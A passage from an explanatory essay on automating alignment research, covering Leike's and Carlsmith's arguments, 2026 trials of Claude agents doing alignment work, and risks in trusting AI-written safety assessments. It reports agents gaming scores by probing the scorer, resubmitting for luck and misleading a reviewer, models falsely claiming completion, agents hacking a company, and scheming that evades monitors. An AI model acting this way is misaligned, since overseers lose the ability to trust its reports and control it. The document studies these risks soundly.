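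Leike has become more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he acknowledges worrying behaviour in earlier models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tests and OpenAI's o3 frequently lying, but thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable. He would have a trusted AI somewhat below superintelligence do thousands of researcher-years of work in a few months. He also told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that people still have to do the work. In May 2026, he announced a new research project at Anthropic and wrote that alignment is only one of many things needed to make AGI go well (Leike, 2026).

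### Carlsmith's comparison of two paths

Carlsmith supports the same plan but defines an alignment MVP more strictly. His version can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He compares two ways of reaching an aligned superintelligence. On the "humans-only path", people do all the alignment research. On the "alignment MVP path", people first build the MVP and then finish the research with its help. His argument for the second path goes like this:

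1. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research at least as well as people, so it would count as an alignment MVP. Weaker systems could count too, and Carlsmith assumes that they are no harder to align.
2. Building an alignment MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
3. If people can build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they can also build an alignment MVP.
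4. They can then still build the aligned superintelligence, because the MVP is at least as good at the research as they are.

So the MVP path works whenever the humans-only path does, and it might work in other cases too, because people might be clever enough for the first step but not for the rest.

The argument succeeds as a comparison, but "no harder" could mean "equally hard". If only a superintelligence could do expert alignment research, every step would still be true, but building the MVP first would save no work. Carlsmith thinks an MVP is much easier to build because superintelligence brings additional problems, though he accepts that people can dispute this.

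The argument also doesn't show that an MVP would be enough. Perhaps nobody can align a superintelligence, even with help from AI systems at the level of human experts. An MVP that only matched those experts would allow more research to be done, and faster, but it might not produce any ideas they couldn't.

It also doesn't show that there is enough time. Suppose people would need 30 years to align a superintelligence by themselves. After five years they have an MVP, which does the remaining 25 years of work ten times as fast, so they finish after seven and a half years. That is still too late if a rival builds a dangerous superintelligence after six years.

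Getting help from AI isn't always worth the trouble. Carlsmith gives the example of folding laundry, which a person can finish long before they could build a robot to do it. He thinks alignment is different because the job is hard, the help would be valuable, and building an AI that can help should be much easier than finishing the job without one.

Critics sometimes describe the plan as making AI systems do our alignment homework. Carlsmith replies that hardly anyone complains about AI doing our cancer research or our programming. He also doubts that anyone expected people to do all the alignment work themselves. In the older picture, people would build a "seed AI" that stayed aligned while it improved itself, which already required the AI to do some alignment research. The disagreement is mostly about how much people have to get right before they can rely on AI's help.

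### How the plan could fail

Carlsmith lists several ways to fail. Some would leave the developer without an alignment MVP, and others could happen even with a good one.

| Does the developer get an alignment MVP? | Reason for failure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No | Too little ability | The AI can't do research at the level of the top experts |
| No | Scheming | The AI can do the research but sabotages it or withholds its best work |
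| No | Poor evaluation | People reward work that cheats the test or flatters their opinions, or they can't judge the work at all |
| No | Too little data | The field is young and offers few examples of good research and few experts to give feedback |
| No | Too little effort | Nobody does the tedious engineering needed to make the AI good at this particular job |
| Yes | Too little research | The MVP comes too late, or gets too little computing power, money or staff |
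| Yes | The problem is too hard | No amount of research at the level of human experts would be enough |

Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be able to do expert alignment research. A rogue AI would eventually face the alignment problem too, because it would need its own successors to share its goals. Someone will therefore probably have an AI capable of this research for at least some period before a catastrophe. His reasoning doesn't establish how long that period would be, or whether the developer would get good research out of the AI.

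Poor evaluation also holds back AI in business and in other sciences, so companies will spend a lot of money improving it anyway. This should help alignment research somewhat, but mistakes there can be harder to fix. If an AI cheats while improving a training program, the new model performs badly and its developers can try again. They might not get another chance if the AI cheats in a study of whether the next model is safe.

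Carlsmith worries more directly about the practical failures than about alignment research being too hard to automate. He has no clever answer to them, since someone has to provide the time, money and effort. OpenAI's team seems to have suffered from this kind of failure well before it had an automated researcher.

### Speeding up the wrong research

When Leike made the proposal, he conceded that an alignment MVP might be very similar to a system that speeds up AI progress more than alignment. Most of the time researchers spend on alignment experiments goes into ordinary machine learning work, and an AI that can do this work for them can also do it for everyone else.

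His main reply was that AI companies will automate machine learning research anyway, as soon as their models are good enough. If so, building an alignment MVP hardly changes the speed of AI progress, and refusing to build one would only leave alignment research to people while everything else speeds up. OpenAI's 2028 target suggests he was right about what companies would try. But the reply is weaker if the alignment team solves a problem that was holding everyone back, such as how to train AI on work that is hard to judge, because companies could use that solution to build better products.

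In his conversation with Filan, Leike added that far fewer people work on alignment than on making AI more capable, so he thought alignment would gain more if both benefited equally from automation. Whether this is right depends on what "equally" means. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, alignment still gets a tenth as much work as capabilities. If AI adds the equivalent of 10,000 researchers to each group, the two groups end up almost the same size.

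Leike's argument depends on the second result, which a company could produce by giving both groups the same computing power. But by Kahn's account, OpenAI's leaders would not give the alignment team even the smaller share they had promised. So the argument is convincing only for a developer that makes alignment a real priority instead of leaving it to the usual budget.

Even with a favourable budget, alignment research might come too late. One commenter on Leike's proposal gave roughly even odds that AI would begin to speed up its own development critically before it had made enough progress on alignment. Leike considers very fast AI progress reasonably likely and sees it as another reason to automate alignment research, because people could never keep up by themselves.

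### The objection that such a system is already dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI capable of solving alignment would be too dangerous to use. In a passage quoted by Carlsmith, Yudkowsky argues that the AI would have to understand human psychology, game theory, computer security and the design of AI systems. It would also have to think in detail about how AI systems go wrong. All of this would help it deceive its developers and escape.

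Soares broadly accepts a further reason, based on how researchers think. Someone who does original research has to keep asking what they are trying to achieve, and may discover that they care about something different from what they thought. An AI that asked itself the same question might decide that it doesn't want what its developers want. Carlsmith calls the strong form of this view "if science then scheming", meaning that any AI able to do science at the level of top human researchers would by default be a schemer.

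Carlsmith agrees that an AI working on a narrower science than alignment research would be safer, other things being equal. But he thinks the extra risk is worth taking, since the training data of leading AI systems already covers the subjects that alignment research involves.

He is not convinced that doing serious science would lead an AI to scheme, because many research tasks are short and an AI can do them without any long-term goal of its own. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and he hoped that the first expert-level AI researchers would resemble them if they arrived soon. In 2022 one commenter under Leike's proposal guessed that superhuman systems would do useful alignment work for five to ten years or more before any of them became deceptive. But according to *Alignment is not solved*, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 already showed high rates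 of deception in tests. Deception in a test is very different from a lasting secret plan, but people can no longer assume that useful systems will be honest.

If expert-level systems turn out to scheme, developers could try to detect the scheming and train it away. As a last resort, they could use a scheming AI only for research they can check thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this last option alarming and thinks developers should first look for a different plan, such as holding back AI development. He would accept using a scheming AI only as a temporary measure, until the research made it possible to build systems that don't scheme.

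Leike considers it an empirical question whether AI will become good at alignment research before it becomes good at escaping. If it does, people can use it fairly safely for a period. By 2026, agents could run alignment experiments, but OpenAI's agents had also hacked into another company. The two skills therefore seem to be developing at about the same time, which is worse than Leike hoped. This doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's view either, because breaking into a company is much easier than defeating everyone who would try to stop an AI from taking over.

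Filan pressed the objection further by asking what would be left for the automated researcher to solve if developers could already align an AI that is creative, plans ahead and understands misalignment very well. Leike answered that a superintelligence would do every kind of task, not only research, and that people would want much more certainty about it than tests can give. He hoped that automated researchers might find a learning method with mathematical guarantees.

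Much of the dispute is over how difficult this remaining part is. If it is most of the alignment problem, as Leike expects, an alignment MVP saves people an enormous amount of work. If nearly all the difficulty is in making the first dangerous AI trustworthy, people still have to do the hardest part themselves, and the MVP can only help afterwards.

### The four tests

An alignment MVP can be slow and expensive, but the methods it discovers must be cheap enough for other developers to adopt. If it finds a way to align superintelligence that makes each system ten times as expensive, less careful developers will probably refuse to use it. Christiano's argument for competitiveness then applies to the MVP's research, even though it didn't apply to the MVP itself. The MVP's developers would have to ask it for an alignment method that is also cheap, which is harder to find than one that works at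 any cost. OpenAI at least counted the problem as solved only if the solution convinced other researchers, which would make rivals more likely to adopt it.

The bar is clearly lower in some respects, because the system needs no customers, can work on small tasks, and doesn't need a full account of human values. It also requires much less new engineering than a brain scanner or chip-destroying machines, since it resembles the AI that companies are already trying to build. But someone has to make it honest about research, which is difficult if it could gain by misleading people. Some of the difficulty moves from building an aligned superintelligence to judging what a less capable AI writes about one.

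The plan has better timing than emulation because the same progress that makes AI dangerous should also make it useful for research. Leike pointed out that a large new model takes a few months to train, so the owner of an alignment MVP would have at least that long before a better model was ready. How much developers could do in that time depends on what slows the research down. If AI made every part of alignment research 100 times as fast, three months would produce as much as 25 years of unaided work. If half of the work consisted of waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up, three months would produce only as much as about six months of unaided work.

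People would find it hard to tell whether the research was right. They have to judge human proposals too, as Leike points out, but they usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to help, and may not have the same reason to trust an AI. People could keep checking the work even after AI did nearly all of it, which Carlsmith's definition allows. They could let the research run and intervene only when they found a problem, as long as they found it before anyone used the result to build the next system.

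## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

Leike's proposal was partly a prediction about systems that did not yet exist. By 2026, AI agents could read papers, write and run code, and change their plans after seeing the results, so researchers could begin to test that prediction. In two trials by Anthropic staff and research fellows, the agents had to improve a numerical score. In a trial led from Princeton University, they worked on open questions and did much worse.

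### Learning from a weaker teacher

If AI systems come to know more than their supervisors, people will have to train them with feedback that is often wrong. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues imitated this situation with two small language models. The weaker model, with half a billion parameters, stood in for the human supervisor. The stronger model, with four billion, learned from the weaker one's labels. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

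Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher picks the preferred reply 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would do so 80 percent of the time if trained on correct labels. The gap is 20 points. If the strong model reaches 70 percent when trained only on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 10 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5.

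Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. With the invented figures above, these PGRs would correspond to 64.6 and 79.4 percent. The agents used a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison gave the agents two advantages. They could invent methods, while the two researchers tuned existing ones. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so some of the 0.97 may come from picking lucky submissions. But the gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is large, and the agents succeeded with several quite different ideas.

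One of these ideas was to estimate how much to trust each label. Suppose the strong model gives a 70 percent chance that people preferred reply A. The teacher's label is B, but its labels are right only 60 percent of the time on similar pairs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that people preferred A is now (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61 percent, so the strong model should still learn A, but with less confidence. This method scored 0.78.

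The methods transferred unevenly to new tasks. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues also tried the label-trusting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's preferences well enough, and they tested only one idea, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail on large models, though nobody has yet seen one succeed there.

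The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. A limit on submissions stopped this only when it was as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it found and disqualified the cheating entries.

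### Repairing ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set stricter rules. Their agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and never saw the test questions. The agents had to reduce one of ten known kinds of bad behaviour in a small open model.

A team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, worked on each failure. Other agents had already surveyed the published methods for the team. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score. It could repeat this cycle for up to 48 hours. It was not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). A second copy of Claude read the code before each run to enforce these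 rules.

The score for one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves. If a model behaves well in 40 percent of cases before training and 88 percent afterwards, the method scores 0.8, because the model gained 48 of a possible 60 points. For each failure, the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks. With scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is only 0.4. A method that leaves even one benchmark unchanged scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easy ones.

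Chen and colleagues report these results for the best method in each main run and give the size of the larger model on which they repeated it.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times the size |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false, under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
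| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
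| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% | 2 times |

A high score on familiar benchmarks might only mean that the model has learned those benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, but some of these closely resembled the visible ones. The visible and hidden tests for power seeking, for example, used different text-adventure games from the same collection.

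The cleanest test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a new scenario and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. An AI judge then rates the worst moment of the conversation from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues did not use Petri to choose the winning methods, so luck in the selection can't explain a good result. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. These conversations were too short to reveal a problem that appears only after an agent has worked for days.

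The improvement also held on the larger models. For deception, the agents developed their method on a model with 2 billion parameters, and it still worked on one with 9 billion. Both models are far smaller than leading commercial systems.

The repairs probably made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but they explain in an appendix that the check catches only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and drops were equally likely, ten drops in ten cases would happen only about once in a thousand tries. Some runs started from the same model, so the cases aren't fully independent, but the loss still looks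 real. In Leike's terms, this is a performance tax. Training against sycophancy may be worth having even if it makes a model worse at following instructions, but a company that sells the model would notice the loss.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human participants received $150 an hour.

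Anthropic rightly does not treat this as a direct contest. The people submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could revise theirs after every score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score contained random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would still overstate its method's true performance by about 8 points.

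The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which figures are compared. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while the ideas of six researchers closed 20 percent on average. This compares the best results of several long searches with typical first attempts. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

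In another test, 30 new runs each started from one of the human ideas, and did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups began by reading the same human literature, so this result doesn't show that the agents no longer need human ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods used one published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents seem to have been very good at adjusting and combining what people had already found.

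This also differs from the earlier trial, where giving each agent a different starting direction helped a lot. Without different directions, all nine agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR just under three times the human one. Perhaps the survey of published methods had the same effect on the later agents as different starting directions.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

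Most of these experiments use a strong AI to repair weak models, but an alignment MVP would have to repair models stronger than itself. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early, partly trained copy of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to repair. The early copy had received some alignment-related training but had missed most of Anthropic's usual process.

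In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one contained about 2,400 examples and closed an average of 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72 percent.

Of the 2026 results, this comes closest to what Leike had in mind, but it has two weaknesses. The agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The difference in ability was also small, at 156 against 158 on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI. A system that can train a slightly stronger successor may be able to repeat the step many times, but only if errors don't build up.

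The monitors flagged cheating less often than in the first trial, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, an agent built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Of the flagged attempts, only a lucky resubmission reached the top three.

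The monitor, itself Claude Opus 4.8, read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. The agents often wrote down what they were doing, and one described resubmission as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating but warns that this may not hold for later models. An agent that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning would be much harder to catch.

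### Research questions without a score

Most research questions have no score that an agent can try to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such questions with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the researchers who had written the paper graded the agent's answer as if they were reviewing for a leading conference. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

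They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. One was about the "personas" of language models, meaning how their character traits are structured and how well people can control them. This topic is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model have changed from the data it was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for GPUs.

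The agents did the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of eleven colleagues whom Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents needed help with only one software bug, though they also needed more time and an instruction to rewrite their papers more clearly.

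The research was poor. The original authors rated both papers as clear rejections, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents started with sensible ideas, similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and dropped them. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent failed to find a working detector and wrote a paper arguing that none existed, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

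More money would probably not have helped, since both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. They also received plenty of criticism, as AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over.

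Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, when they reran the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they found nearly all the same faults. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. They plan to repeat the work with newer systems, which may soon give a different result.

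Chen's agents and Kirgis's main agents ran on the same model, so a lack of general ability can't fully explain why it beat experienced researchers in one trial and failed so clearly in the other. The set-ups differed in many ways. With a score, an agent can quickly judge whether an approach is worth another day of work, which is the judgement these agents made worst.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents reported negative results and gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. This is encouraging, but the agents had no score to raise, so they had less to gain from cheating.

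### The missing score

Anthropic calls problems with a clear measure of success "crisp" and others "fuzzy", and says alignment research often involves the fuzzy kind. It describes the weak-to-strong result as "certainly not a sign" that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists. In that trial, the researchers could calculate the PGR only because they had the correct labels, which they hid from the agents. With a system that knows more than any person, nobody would have the correct labels for the questions that matter most, so nobody could calculate the PGR.

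The ten benchmarks are similarly limited because they measure failures that people have already seen and described. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves agents with no score to improve. A benchmark for deception is also poor evidence about a scheming system, because such a system would have a strong reason to pass.

An alignment MVP is supposed to make a more capable successor safe, but nobody has a score for that safety. Without one, agents would have to work on tasks where human judgement is unreliable and mistakes can pass unnoticed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues consider this the main danger.

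Anthropic hopes agents will find a weak-to-strong method that works across many fields. People could then use it to train other agents to judge fuzzy work, such as whether someone has planned a research project well. The plan is reasonable, but it depends on the kind of transfer that has been least reliable so far.

### How much of Anthropic's AI research Claude leads

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least does large parts under close direction. It does not work fully by itself in any area Anthropic measured.

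These are Anthropic's own figures, and Claude helped produce them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. If that model tends to overrate Claude's part in the work, the index will be too high. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor its key measurements.

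OpenAI is also trying to automate research and published an update on that work in early September. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI mentioned in the update that it had paused some of its training after its models broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face.

Claude's share of the tasks doesn't measure how much it speeds up the work. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to check what it does.

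We also can't tell from these figures whether alignment research gains more than capability research. Raj reports that in one week of July, safety research used about 6 percent of the computing power for all of Anthropic's AI research and about 12 percent of that for research driven by AI. Safety's larger share of the automated work is mildly encouraging, but the data cover one week at one company, and Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs little computing power.

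There is some reason to expect agents to help capability research more than alignment research. Capability researchers have many well-defined problems, and Kirgis and colleagues list several on which agents have already beaten human experts, such as training small language models. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly because feedback is harder to get. Their agents could try roughly 150 methods per failure because each took half an hour to train. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for two days, five agents could test just five methods in the same 48 hours.

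### The four tests

These systems fall well short of Carlsmith's alignment MVP, since the agents in the Princeton trial did not come close to expert work on either question. The Anthropic trials support a narrower division of labour, in which people decide what to measure and build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. This could still be very useful, but it leaves people to choose the measures and build the tests, which nobody knows how to do for a superintelligence.

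Building the agents was easy compared with every other proposal so far. They are commercial models with a few extra tools, and in the first trial Wen and colleagues got better results when they prescribed less of how the agents worked. But Wen and colleagues expect the main obstacle in alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. They had tried hard to make their own tests resistant to cheating, but the agents still found several ways around them.

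The trials are encouraging about how quickly agents could make progress on any problem where results can be scored. The agents needed days, and a company could run thousands of them at once. Anthropic already runs about 30,000 agents on research and engineering at any given time. However, most of that work is not alignment research, and the same agents can shorten the time until the next, more dangerous system is ready.

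Checking the agents' results worked best when the researchers kept a test that the agents could neither see nor influence. People could also still understand the agents' methods. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying them than they would have spent inventing them, as Leike predicted. They expect methods to become harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results, and some may become too strange to follow.

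Checking the research well was slow when there was no score to measure it by. Shadow evaluations need experts who already know the question well and can spend days on a review, which is why Kirgis and colleagues completed only two. AI reviewers would be much cheaper, and they rejected both papers. But both papers deserved rejection, so this doesn't show whether the reviewers can recognise good research or would have rejected any paper.

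## Trusting AI-written safety research from one generation to the next

An alignment MVP has to help people align a more capable successor, which then helps them align the next system. At every step, someone must decide whether the new system is safe to use. As AI does more of the research, that decision depends increasingly on what AI has written. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that developers could release a dangerous system even if none of the AIs doing the research tried to deceive them.

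### From Agent N to Agent N+1

Bowkis and colleagues number the agents in order of capability. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers on ways to align Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, using all the evidence to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer releases Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the work with each generation.

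The plan needs an Agent 0 that is not scheming. The hope is that each later agent will be only slightly more capable than its predecessor, so that the predecessor can do the research needed to align it.

An assessment must show that the risk is low, and it must also be calibrated. If a developer rates a hundred agents 99 percent likely to be safe, about 99 of them should be. When Agent N+1 will do research, the developer must also assess whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. An agent with no hidden aims could still fail this requirement if nobody can tell its good work from its bad work.

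Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that an assessment could look convincing but be wrong, leading the developer to confidently release a misaligned agent. They set aside two other ways the plan can fail. An agent may already be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody may find a way to align the next agent, in which case the developer knows it and can stop.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Experts reliably agree on whether someone has completed a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but they may disagree about the result of a fuzzy one. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a photograph of a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one.

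The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Science has many examples of such flawed judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up this belief only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

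Alignment research depends on several tasks like this. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful agent by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they measure stand-ins, such as its answers on honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or the behaviour of weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how much these results reveal about the agent itself, combine many uncertain results into one probability, and decide which lines of research deserve more effort. The agents in the Princeton trial were especially bad at this last task.

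Developers can't simply keep the fuzzy tasks for people and give the crisp ones to AI, because tasks that look crisp are full of small judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret an ambiguous conversation and what to put in its report. In the early stages, people still make the large judgements. Later, agents would invent new methods and measures and write much of the assessment. By then people would have about as much insight into the research as a funding body has into the projects it pays for.

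### Errors that escape reviewers

AI agents already produce convincing proofs of false statements and exaggerate what they have achieved. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from the first half of 2026 on programming tasks that were impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Human researchers make errors too, but there are reasons to expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find.

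One reason is that developers train agents on human approval. In a hypothetical case, an agent writes 1,000 papers, 100 of which contain a serious error. Reviewers catch 90 of those, so 910 papers pass and 10 of them are wrong. The developer then trains the agent until it no longer makes the kinds of error that reviewers catch. It writes another 1,000 papers, 10 of which contain a serious error, and all 1,000 pass. The agent has improved, but a paper that passes review is about as likely to be wrong as before (1.0 percent against 1.1 percent). The reviewers found 90 errors the first time and none the second, so they could easily conclude that the agent no longer makes any.

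Agents also make mistakes that a person would not. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read the name and infer the test's purpose. A reviewer who knows about this problem can fix it in seconds, but few would think to look. Later, the research may rest on concepts that people don't have, and reviewers then couldn't follow the argument even if they knew where to look.

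The amount of research makes these problems worse, because reviewers have less time for each paper. If an agent invents a faulty measure of alignment, everyone who uses that measure repeats the fault.

Most sciences recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. This works well in physics, where people can test most ideas, and less well in psychology. In alignment, the experiment that exposes a bad assessment may be the release of a misaligned agent. This danger is much greater with future agents than with present ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company in the summer of 2026, people found out and could learn from it. Developers can learn this way only while their agents are too weak to do irreparable damage.

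### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave.

Suppose the developer initially thinks the agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Suppose also that a paper always gives a favourable result if the agent is not scheming, and gives one a third of the time if it is. Each favourable paper then counts 3 to 1 in favour of "not scheming". If the ten papers are independent, the developer can multiply these odds to get 59,049 to 1, which puts the chance that the agent is scheming at about 0.002 percent.

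Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, which has a 10 percent chance of being false. If it is false, the papers will be favourable whether or not the agent is scheming. Imagine 2,000 agents, half of them scheming. All 1,000 that are not scheming get ten favourable papers. The 100 schemers for which the assumption is false also get ten. The other 900 almost certainly get at least one bad result. So 1,100 agents pass, and 100 of them, about 9 percent, are scheming. A developer who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 5,000.

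| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if all rest on the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

After the first few papers, more papers that rely on the same assumption add almost nothing. One equally strong paper that does not need the assumption would reduce the chance of scheming from 9 percent to about 3 percent, which is more than another 90 papers that need it could do. This is a serious weakness, because automated research is attractive mainly for the number of papers it can produce.

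AI agents are likely to share assumptions in their research, because they may be copies of one model with the same training. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, for example, all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The people who review the work also have blind spots in common.

Some of these links are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same tool to look inside a model. Safety engineers already draw diagrams of which pieces of evidence depend on which, and alignment researchers could do the same. But a diagram only shows the links people know about, and the links can change. If Agent N+1 learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at once. The developer could also ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers. That would make the evidence simpler to combine, but everything would then depend on how well the agent chose.

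### A chain of ten assessments

The developer needs a correct assessment for every generation. If each of ten assessments independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, each assessment would need to be about 99.5 percent reliable.

Shared errors have the opposite effect here. If all ten assessments depend on a single possible flaw, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 95 percent. That is higher than if the errors were independent, but if the flaw is present, nobody in the chain is likely to notice it.

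An early mistake is worse than a late one. If a developer releases a scheming Agent 3, that agent will help assess Agent 4, and the developer can't rely on that assessment or any later one, however good it looks.

### Leike's ways around fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike accepts much of this. In *Alignment is not solved*, he calls automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task and reports that his team made little progress on such tasks despite focusing on them for much of 2025. He isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had correct answers didn't benefit much from careful reasoning.

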